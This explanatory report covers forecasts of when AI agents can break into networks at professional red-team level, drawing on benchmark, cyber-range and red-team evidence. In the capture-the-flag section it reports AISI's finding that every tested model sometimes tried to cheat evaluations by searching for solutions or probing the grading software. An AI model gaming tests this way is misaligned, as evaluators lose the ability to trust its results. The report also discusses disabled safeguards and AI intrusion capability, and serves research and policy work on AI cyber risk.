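# Forecasting when AI can break into networks on its own at the level of a professional red team

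## What is being forecast?

Forecasts of autonomous AI intrusion estimate when an AI system can, without human help, break into an organisation's computer network and reach a set goal there as well as a professional red team could. A red team is a group of specialists who attack an organisation, at its request, the way a real adversary would. In early 2024 the best available models could barely complete beginners' hacking exercises, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI models. As of December 2026, the best models complete whole intrusions of simulated company networks. AI systems have therefore already passed some versions of the threshold, while other versions remain untested.

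### Red teams and penetration tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* in its security glossary as a group of people authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise. The team aims to improve the enterprise's security by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and which defences work. NIST's entry for *Red Team Blue Team Approach* adds a blue team, which has to defend the organisation over a significant period and in realistic working conditions. In a *red team exercise*, as NIST defines it, the attackers try to compromise the organisation's missions or business processes, a wider target than any one computer.

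A penetration test is also an authorised attack, and people often confuse it with a red team engagement. The security practitioner Miessler, in *The difference between a penetration test and a red team engagement*, blames sales and marketing staff, who use whichever term gets more reaction from the customer. The consultancy PwC, in *Red teaming and penetration testing*, says a standard penetration test looks for as many weaknesses as possible, usually with little attention to staying hidden. Miessler instead thinks both kinds of test pursue particular results, not a full list of weaknesses.

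The half about staying hidden matters more for the forecast. An AI system that gets through an unwatched network has done something close to a penetration test, whereas a red team usually has to do the same work while a blue team tries to detect it. The simulated networks on which AISI tested models up to April 2026 had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Forecasters define "red-team level" differently, and much of their disagreement is about whether anyone is defending the network.

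### Why an intrusion is a chain

An exploit is a way of using a weakness in a system to do something its owner did not allow. A single exploit rarely gets an attacker all the way to their goal. In a multi-step intrusion, which specialists also call exploit chaining, each step gives the attacker the access needed for the next, from first entry to final goal.

An attacker has to complete each stage of a network attack to reach the next, so a model that fails early never gets to use whatever skill it has at later stages. In April 2026, for example, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could not finish a simulated attack on an industrial site. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computing that came before the industrial equipment, so its failure revealed little about how it would have handled the equipment.

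If an intrusion has n steps and an attacker gets past each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. AISI's best-known simulated attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. An attacker with 95% reliability per step would complete all 32 about 19% of the time. At 99%, the figure is about 73%. Real attempts are more complicated, since an attacker can retry a step or look for another route, and an early mistake can make later steps harder. Even so, a modest gain in reliability per step can turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. A forecaster who watches only completed intrusions may therefore see none for a long time and then a sudden jump.

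After getting into a network, an attacker still has to complete the other steps in the chain, and a defender who notices any one of them may be able to stop the rest. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) repeats the old saying that defenders must protect everything while attackers need to succeed only once. That is a fair description of getting in, but not of the steps that follow. A test without defenders removes the risk that the attacker will be noticed and stopped during those steps.

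### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it has to act, so testers turn it into an agent, which is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and a memory and runs it in a loop, passing its commands to a computer and returning the results before the next step.

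Scaffolds can greatly affect how well an agent performs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares agents on SWE-bench, a public set of software-engineering problems. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised average success by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold, although the gap later showed signs of closing. An agent may therefore do poorly on a hacking test because its scaffold is poor.

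It may also reflect a small token budget. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the budget is the maximum number a model may use in one attempt. It is a rough measure of how much computing the attempt can use. Until late 2025 the budget seemed to matter little, because models soon got lost or stuck and extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI and the security company Irregular then tried much larger budgets on newer models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost around $10 on average, and no run reached $60.

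AISI found that the success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is between five and six points for each of about 4.6 doublings. The relation cannot hold forever, since success stops at 100%, but over the range that matters, the same model can fall short of a threshold at one budget and pass it at another. A forecast therefore needs to state a budget as well as a date.

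### What "autonomous" means

"Autonomous" here means only that no human helps the AI agent during the attempt. A human still chooses the target, sets the goal and starts the agent, so the agent doesn't have to decide for itself to attack anyone. AISI states that it directed Claude Mythos Preview to attack and gave it the network access to do so.

The starting point of a test therefore matters, because an agent can get help before the test begins as well as during it. In AISI's first two simulated networks, the attacker started with a foothold inside, so the agent skipped a part of the job that a red team may have to do itself. AI can also enable serious harm before it is autonomous, because a criminal who steps in whenever the agent gets stuck can make good use of a model that would fail alone.

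Safeguards, the training and filters that make a released model refuse or block harmful requests, add another complication. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for its latest and hardest test because it wanted to know what they could do, and it notes that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. Safeguards also vary in how long they hold back a determined attacker. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get round the protections of two models released six months apart, but AISI had also found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. Safeguards offer little protection once a comparable open-weight model exists, since anyone can download and alter it.

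### Four kinds of evidence

Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) are self-contained security puzzles that a model solves by recovering a hidden piece of text. They test individual skills that an intrusion requires. AISI grades its tasks by the experience a human would need to solve them, from less than a year for apprentice tasks to ten years or more for expert tasks, but even the expert tasks test those skills in isolation.

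A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks that resemble those in AISI's collection. Time horizons are the most direct evidence of the speed of progress because they can be compared across successive models, and the number of months in which the horizon doubles has become the most commonly cited statistic in the field. AISI warns that the trend cannot be used to predict when AI will reach a particular threshold.

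Cyber ranges are simulated networks built for practising or testing attacks. Tests on them come closest to measuring what is being forecast, because an agent has to link the steps of an attack itself, but the results apply only to networks like the one simulated. Expert surveys can ask about anything, including well-defended companies on which nobody has published a test, but they yield opinions, often about something slightly different. For example, Cybersecurity Dive reported that 57% of respondents to a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, thought AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term, but that result gives no date for autonomous intrusion.

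Results on cyber ranges have changed the question most. In December 2025, AISI reported that models still struggled with realistic challenges that required success at several stages, according to techUK's summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Within a year, two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

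Target networks can be divided into three kinds. An undefended network has weak security and nobody responding to attacks, a hardened one has strong security settings but nobody responding, and a defended one has people or systems that detect the attacker and respond. AI agents have now completed intrusions into simulated undefended and hardened networks. Professional red teams normally work against defended networks, and tests on AISI's ranges have not yet shown whether an agent can succeed there. Forecasting in December 2026 therefore means deciding which versions of the threshold have already been passed and estimating when models will pass the rest.

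### Who uses the forecasts

The National Academies, private non-profit institutions that have advised the US government since the 1860s, published their consultation in June 2026 to inform near-term decisions in government and the private sector. It makes no formal recommendations, but its argument is a reason to forecast a date. AI can readily reduce the steps and time an attack takes. Defensive work, such as checking alerts or installing fixes without breaking anything, requires coordination between teams and is harder to speed up. The National Academies therefore expect attackers to benefit first. Defenders may gain the advantage later, because they can see inside their own systems and have AI check and repair them continuously. Paul England, who co-wrote the consultation, said the task is to "shorten the interval between these two regimes" in a press release by Galvin (2026), *AI Will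 Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*.

Governments have to decide how to delay the spread of this capability and how to use the extra time. The National Academies discuss controlling access to the strongest models, limiting their distribution and restricting exports of critical hardware, but judge that none of these measures is likely to last as the technology spreads. The value of a delay depends on how close the threshold is and how fast others catch up. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, bases its case for urgent defensive work on how fast others catch up. It reports that, by most assessments, China either already has comparable models or will have them in slightly less than a year.

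Capability is only one input to such decisions. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that testing what a model can do identifies a hazard, but the risk also depends on how often attackers would find the capability practical to use and how much damage would follow. A government that treats the date a model reaches a capability as the date a wave of attacks will begin ignores both factors.

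AI developers have to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards and who should get it first. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI tests models before and after release and works with companies to strengthen safeguards based on the results. Some developers also give key defenders early access to their most capable models. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, presents early access as a way to give defenders more time. How much time they get depends on how soon attackers obtain similar models, so this policy also relies on a forecast, even if it is unstated.

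Network defenders may have the most practical use for the date, though they have the least control over it. In spring 2026 the British government wrote to business leaders about AI-driven attacks. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* presented the advice alongside AISI's finding that capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The government recommended measures that businesses should already have been taking against conventional attacks. By December the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, wanted organisations to fix weaknesses in internet-facing systems within hours rather than days, and considered a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The agency also expects open models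 to reach comparable capability during 2027, which can help a company decide whether to replace an old, unpatchable system this year or next.

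## What would count as professional red-team level?

A definition of professional red-team level has to begin with what human professionals achieve. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, runs red team assessments of American organisations, usually at their request, and publishes accounts of some of them. In one assessment the defenders noticed nothing for months, while in another the defenders cut off CISA's first attack within twenty minutes.

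### What human red teams achieve

In 2022 a CISA team attacked a large critical infrastructure operator that, according to CISA (2023), had a mature security programme. The team gained lasting access, moved between several distant sites and reached systems next to the organisation's most sensitive ones, but did not get into the sensitive systems themselves. An extra login check kept it out of one, and CISA says the assessment ended before the team could carry out a workable plan against a second.

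The following year CISA attacked a large federal agency without warning it. The exercise took about eight months, and the team spent three of them working openly with the defenders to improve their methods. CISA reports that the defenders noticed nothing before then, even after the team had met its first goals and begun imitating cruder attackers to attract attention. The team took full control of the agency's domain, the system of shared accounts and permissions that governs most of an organisation's office computers, and went on into a partner organisation's network. On the way, it hit a dead end in a separate part of the network, which it fully controlled but could not use to reach the office computers, so it had to break into those by another route.

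CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a third case, in which the defenders fought back. The red team had about three months and no prior knowledge of the organisation's technology. Its deceptive emails to 13 employees failed, but it found another way in and controlled the domain about two weeks later. The defenders detected much of the activity only after CISA had formally notified them of the weakness the team had used. They then cut the team back to four machines over several weeks. The team still reached some of the sensitive systems, but it never found a path to the network of industrial devices. Eventually both sides agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the team and only report what they saw, so that the test could continue. CISA adds that its teams often get into this kind of account system and rarely meet defenders who can secure and monitor it well.

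In August 2026 CISA published two assessments that it had run at the same time with nearly identical methods. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the team took over four computers and eventually the whole domain at a government services organisation. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) explains that security software raised alerts, but the defenders never noticed the attack because they were overwhelmed by thousands of routine alerts. At the other organisation, a water utility, the team entered three computers, which the defenders isolated after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, ending the attack. CISA then had the utility's staff give it a starting position inside the network, and from there it took over the domain and reached cloud accounts. The defenders stopped part of this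 second attempt too, including a move towards the utility's control network.

CISA's red team failed to get into the water utility, and a tester would have recorded the same result as a failure for an AI agent. Matching a professional red team therefore has to mean succeeding about as often as professionals do against similar defenders, rather than every time. These five cases are far too few to estimate that rate. They also suggest that "defended" is an imprecise term. The government services organisation had security software and staff to watch it, but they made no practical difference for most of the attack.

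### RAND's levels of attacker

In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, drew up the best-known scale of attackers to help AI companies decide how well to protect their models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scale's five "operational capacity" levels, each of which describes the resources behind a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker |
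|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal group |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored group |
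| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

Attackers at the higher levels also have infrastructure and, if they are states, legal cover. OC3 includes insiders too, who have less money and skill but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, with each level including the capacities of those below it.

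CISA's assessments are closest to OC3 in duration, while a lone specialist hired for a few weeks is closer to OC2. Both are professional, but the two levels' budgets differ by a factor of a hundred, so a forecast of "professional" AI hacking is ambiguous unless it specifies the level.

The scale also measures an attacker's inputs rather than results. A tester can observe that an agent completed an intrusion, but to place the agent at OC3, the tester has to argue that ten professionals would have needed months to do the same. The comparison is even harder at OC4 and OC5 because those operations can involve recruiting spies and entering buildings, which an agent could be unable to do even if it equaled the hackers involved.

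### Measuring time and difficulty

The time that hacking tasks take human professionals gives a more direct comparison. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario about how AI might develop, defines an AI's *hacking horizon* as the time T for which the AI can solve 50% of the hacking tasks that would take a top professional team of five people time T. The AI must do this at cost parity, using no more computing than the humans' wages would buy.

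A hacking horizon of five hours therefore represents up to 25 hours of skilled work. AISI's time horizons instead measure how long a human expert needs, and the figure quoted earlier uses an 80% success rate and a fixed token budget. A five-hour horizon therefore means something quite different on each measure.

Dean also needed to link the horizon to something testers could observe, and chose Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human teams needed up to 25 hours for the hardest problems. Organisers select problems that people can solve, whereas a real attacker may have to try several approaches before one works. Dean assumes about five equally slow approaches, and so treats a perfect score on 25-hour competition problems as a hacking horizon of only five hours. The reasoning is sensible, but five is a guess, and assuming ten would halve the horizon.

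A second measure, *top-hacker-equivalents*, is the size of the team of top professionals that an AI could replace on tasks of a given length, meaning that the AI would complete 95% of the tasks more cheaply or quickly than the team. To calculate it, Dean multiplies the hacking horizon by five people and divides by the length of the task. A horizon of 400 hours gives 2,000 hours of work, which equals 250 people for one eight-hour day or ten people for a month of 200 working hours. Although the horizon is based on 50% success and the new measure on 95%, Dean doesn't adjust for the difference.

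Even within one forecast, the choice of task length alone can change the date by well over a year. Dean projected that the best internal model of the scenario's leading US company could replace one top hacker on day-long tasks by December 2025. On month-long tasks, the projected number of top hackers it could replace was still below one in April 2027 and reached ten by August 2027.

Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, scores the difficulty of the attack instead. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a scale that covers whole operations and six capabilities:

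- discovering weaknesses in software
- developing exploits for them
- gathering intelligence about the target
- operational security, which mainly means staying hidden
- social engineering, or deceiving people
- planning and coordinating the operation

Scores normally run from 0 to 10. Irregular calls a challenge easy if it scores below 4, medium from 4 to 6.9, hard from 7 to 8.9 and expert from 9 to 10. These bands describe difficulty for people. A newcomer to security research can solve an easy challenge, and a medium one takes an experienced researcher. An extreme operation can score above 10, which would correspond to a team of world-class experts, but Irregular knows of no existing test that difficult.

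For each step of an attack, the designers score every capability except planning. If those five scores are c₁ to c₅, the score for the step is

ln(exp(c₁) + exp(c₂) + … + exp(c₅) − 4).

A step's score depends mostly on its hardest part, and other difficulties add a little. For example, two capabilities at 3.0 give a step score of 3.7, while one at 3.0 and one at 1.9 give 3.2. The designers combine the n steps in the same way, subtracting n − 1 where the formula above has 4, and then add one fifth of the planning score, which is at most two points.

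Irregular applied the scale to a public ten-step imitation of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian foreign intelligence. The two hardest steps scored 3.0 and 3.4, both in the easy band, so a newcomer might manage any one of the steps. The whole operation scored 5.4, in the medium band, which calls for someone experienced. Most of the difference came from the number of steps, since ten steps of 3.0 each would come to about 5.3 even before planning is counted.

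The attacker's name can mislead, because an agent that completed this exercise would have copied a state-backed group's publicly known methods at a medium level of difficulty, which is far from matching the group. Staying hidden also added almost nothing to the difficulty of the two hardest steps. Someone comparing agents with red teams needs the score for each capability as well as the total, and Irregular recommends publishing both.

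SOLVE+ leaves out physical actions and general programming skill, and its scores depend on human judgement, though reference tables and peer review constrain that judgement. Each score describes a test, so it is evidence about an agent only once the agent has taken that test.

### Developers' safety thresholds

AI companies have published thresholds for deciding when a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two for dangerous capabilities, High and, above that, Critical. OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it also requires such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan a release.

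OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The first is to find and develop working zero-day exploits, which use weaknesses unknown to the software's maker, in many hardened and critical real-world systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. It had rated earlier models High.

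The Critical threshold is in one respect higher than professional red-team level. According to eWeek, CISA identified no zero-day weakness in its 2026 assessments, and took over both domains through badly configured systems, exposed passwords and excessive permissions. An agent could match that performance without inventing anything and still fall below Critical. The threshold is lower in another respect, because it requires hardened targets but not defenders who respond. It also specifies no success rate or cost.

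Saying that a company "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold is also a weaker claim than saying that it has. A cautious company will act on a threshold before anyone has shown that a model meets it, so the announcement may come before the capability.

Thresholds can also change while forecasters wait for a model to cross them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after the Astra finding and after another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, defines the cyber risk by its effects, such as making large, sophisticated attacks much easier for malicious actors. A model could do that by helping people, even if it couldn't complete an intrusion alone.

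Anthropic revises its rules even more often. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July was the fifth to take effect in under five months. The policy provides for risk reports and external review of them, so to learn how Anthropic judges a particular model, an outsider has to read the report on that model alongside the version of the policy in force at the time.

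### A ladder of five thresholds

These yardsticks measure different things, and none covers everything a red team does, so the ladder below combines them. The ladder is this report's own arrangement, not a published standard.

1. **Expert-level isolated tasks.** The agent solves single security problems that normally require an expert, such as finding a weakness or writing an exploit for it.
2. **An undefended network.** The agent completes a full intrusion, from its starting point to a set goal, where security is weak and nobody responds.
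3. **A hardened network.** The agent does the same against strong security settings, still with nobody responding.
4. **A defended network.** The agent reaches its goal before people or systems that detect and respond to attacks can stop it.
5. **Professional operations.** The agent sustains such intrusions for weeks, about as reliably as a professional team and at no greater cost.

Moving from isolated tasks to an undefended network adds planning, which Irregular scores separately. The next step hardens the network, making it the kind of target OpenAI names in its Critical threshold. The step after that adds active defenders, whom CISA's teams also face. The length of the last step is based on CISA's and RAND's months-long operations, and its reliability and cost requirements are based on Dean's measures.

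An agent might not complete the steps in order. It might beat a defended network whose staff ignore their alerts but fail on an unmonitored network that is very well configured. Anyone making a claim about the fourth step therefore has to describe how good the defenders were.

### What a forecast has to fix

Even with a step chosen, four conditions can move the date: reliability, stealth, cost and starting access.

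How reliable an attacker needs to be depends on how many targets would be acceptable. Suppose an agent succeeds against 10% of similar organisations. A criminal who doesn't care which one is breached could try 50 of them and, if the attempts were independent, would have a 99.5% chance of at least one success. A red team with one client would have a 10% chance. RAND makes the same distinction when it scores the chance that a single operation succeeds and notes that the combined chance rises with the number of attempts.

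Long operations require even more reliability, because the risk of failure builds up over weeks of work as it does over the steps of a chain. Agents can often retry, but in a defended network a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

For this reason, stealth has to be considered from the start. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI found that models able to work alone for longer were making brute-force attacks possible, which succeed by trying many possibilities. Such persistence helps most where nobody is watching. More computing power may therefore bring forward the dates for undefended and hardened networks more than for defended ones.

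A forecaster also has to decide how much stealth to require. The federal agency never noticed CISA's team, while the defenders in the three-month assessment found much of the intrusion but some of their sensitive systems were still compromised. If detection counts as failure, only the operation against the federal agency succeeded. The ladder's test is whether anyone stops the agent before it reaches its goal, which is less strict but closer to what a victim would care about.

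Cost assumptions can make an agent look worse or better than it is compared with human professionals. RAND's OC3 allows up to $1 million for one operation, so an agent's failure on a $100 token budget doesn't show that it would fail with a professional budget. Comparing the agent's cost with a human team's full price can also mislead. RAND points out that states reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for, which makes one more operation much cheaper than the first. An agent might therefore become cheaper than a newly hired team long before it becomes cheaper than an intelligence agency.

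Starting access matters a great deal, though it may be the easiest condition to overlook. In a single assessment of the water utility, the same professionals failed from outside and took control of the domain from inside. An agent that begins with a foothold has to match only the second attempt. Its success would be evidence that it can move through a network, but would leave open whether it could have got in and stayed in for more than twenty minutes.

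## What do capture-the-flag results show?

Capture-the-flag results gave forecasters their first usable trend in AI hacking. They are evidence about the lowest step of the ladder, expert-level performance on isolated tasks. The best models now solve most of the tasks with published results.

### How a benchmark works

The designer of a capture-the-flag task builds a small system with a weakness and hides a flag, usually a string of letters and numbers, where only someone who exploits the weakness can read it. The agent gets a description of the task, a command line and often some of the target's files. It passes if it submits the correct flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of its work, and testers can easily run the same tasks many times on each new model.

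Most benchmarks report *pass@1*, the average share of single attempts that succeed. Some report *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. OpenAI uses pass@12 for its own capture-the-flag set, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Scores on the two measures can't be compared directly, because a model that solves a task one time in five has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in twelve attempts.

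An agent that submits the correct flag may not have obtained it in the intended way. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models searching the internet for solutions and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in ways like these at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher. AISI staff also read transcripts, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated the scores AISI publishes.

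### Cybench, from 17.5% to 100%

To turn scores into a trend, testers also need to know how hard each task is for people. Hacking competitions provide this information because organisers record when each team submits a flag. Zhang, Perry and colleagues built *Cybench*, the benchmark that Dean used, from 40 tasks set in four competitions between 2022 and 2024. They rated each task by its *first solve time*, the time the first human team needed to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Each competition drew at least 500 teams, so the first to solve a task was unusually fast, and an ordinary professional would probably take longer.

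In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Without guidance, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven (17.5%), and GPT-4o solved five. No unguided model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, although most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded. The hardest task had taken people about 25 hours.

The time humans took to solve a challenge predicted the models' success so well that a tester could summarise a model's ability as a number of minutes and track how that number rises. The time-horizon estimates in the next section use the same idea.

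Zhang and colleagues also split each task into a series of questions, such as which file contained the weakness, so that a model could earn partial credit. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of these questions correctly, the highest share of any model, but reached the flag in only 10% of tasks, even with the questions to guide it. Models at that time could often get single steps right but still fail to finish a small puzzle.

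By April 2026 Cybench was of little use for measuring the best models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks Anthropic gave it, in each of ten attempts. Anthropic left out five other tasks because of infrastructure constraints. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, had also scored 100%, so Cybench scores could not distinguish the two. Anthropic now considers the benchmark too easy to be informative about the best models, and Epoch AI calls it essentially saturated. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), describes a wider pattern in which "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

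Some of the rise on Cybench could be due to memorisation, because the competition organisers published detailed solutions that may be in the training data of later models. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found little overlap between the solved tasks and the models' training data, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their check did not cover newer models. Memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, though, because AISI saw a similar rise on a separate set of tasks.

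### AISI's four tiers

AISI's suite tests skills including finding and exploiting weaknesses, working out what compiled programs do, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. By July 2026 it had 96 tasks in four tiers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the make-up of the 70 tasks it uses to compare models over time.

| Tier | Who could typically solve the tasks | Tasks |
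|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with roughly 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with 10 years or more | 8 |

In earlier publications, AISI described apprentice tasks as requiring less than a year of experience, so the labels are approximate. Models have still clearly improved. AISI reports that they completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks on average in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI.

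The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the same model scored about 85% on apprentice tasks and 95% on non-expert ones, the two easier tiers. These scores are closer to 73% than one might expect, partly because AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the two harder tiers and only 2.5 million on the two easier ones. The differences in score between tiers therefore don't reflect difficulty alone.

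A few weeks later, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that appeared to lower the Mythos Preview score. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives these pass rates on expert tasks in AISI's advanced suite:

- GPT-5.5: 71.4%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 68.6%
- GPT-5.4: 52.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 48.6%

Mythos Preview scored 68.6% here and 73% in the earlier results, but a small change in the set of tasks, or a fresh round of attempts, would be enough to explain the difference. All four percentages correspond to a whole number of successes out of 105, as they would if each of 21 tasks were attempted five times. If AISI used the same number of attempts for the earlier score, Mythos Preview went from 77 successes to 72. The standard error would be over four percentage points even if all 105 attempts were independent, and repeated attempts at the same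 task aren't. The drop is therefore no evidence that Mythos Preview got worse, and GPT-5.5's lead of about three successes doesn't show that it was better than Mythos Preview.

In later tests, models came closer to solving the whole suite. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimates that each of these tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit.

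By July, models that anyone can download also had this ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

### Chatbots in 2025, agents in 2026

Two RAND studies used the same challenges, first with people and then with agents. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised controlled trial commissioned by AISI and run between September 2025 and January 2026. Its 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used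 as chatbots. Everyone attempted three attack chains covering network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

AI access generally did not lead to a statistically significant increase in how many people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was also not statistically significant.

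These results are weaker evidence of no effect than they might appear. Splitting 157 people by AI access and then by skill leaves small groups, in which even a useful gain can fail to reach significance. Safeguards also interfered. Half the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues found the clearest help for novices on the first questions of each chain, which suggests that the chatbots were better at helping people start a chain than finish it.

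RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents working without human participants (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It used Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models available in April 2026. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had been given up to eight hours.

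The comparison cannot separate the effect of newer models from the effect of letting them act directly. The newer models worked as agents with access to tools, whereas in the trial a person had to understand the chatbot's advice and carry it out. By June, the null result in May would have been a badly misleading measure of what AI could do, but it would also be a mistake to credit the whole change to smarter models. The chatbots of 2025 may have been able to do much more with a scaffold around them.

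A smaller problem with counting the RAND result as full autonomy is that a person occasionally had to intervene when a process hung. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target, so not every success was independent. And although the paper's title refers to novices, no novices took part in the new test. RAND inferred that they could get the same results because the instructions required no expertise. That inference is reasonable if novices can install the software.

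The RAND challenges were longer than a typical capture-the-flag puzzle because each joined several stages of an attack, so they also offer a little evidence about AI's ability to link steps. But the targets were passive and known to be vulnerable, and Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter the attack.

### Planted flaws and real ones

In most capture-the-flag tasks, the designer has planted a weakness, and the agent knows that a solution exists. An agent examining real software doesn't know this, so it can spend hours on code that contains nothing useful, or overlook a flaw that looks harmless.

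*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US consulting firm and defence contractor Booz Allen, tested this difference directly by asking models to find flaws in compiled software without its source code. One target was a small program with a planted flaw, much like a conventional benchmark, and both American and Chinese models scored near the maximum on it. The other was a large library in real use, with a real, previously unreported flaw. Booz Allen says all nine leading models it tested through their developers' online services scored zero on it. One of them examined the right component but classified it as safe.

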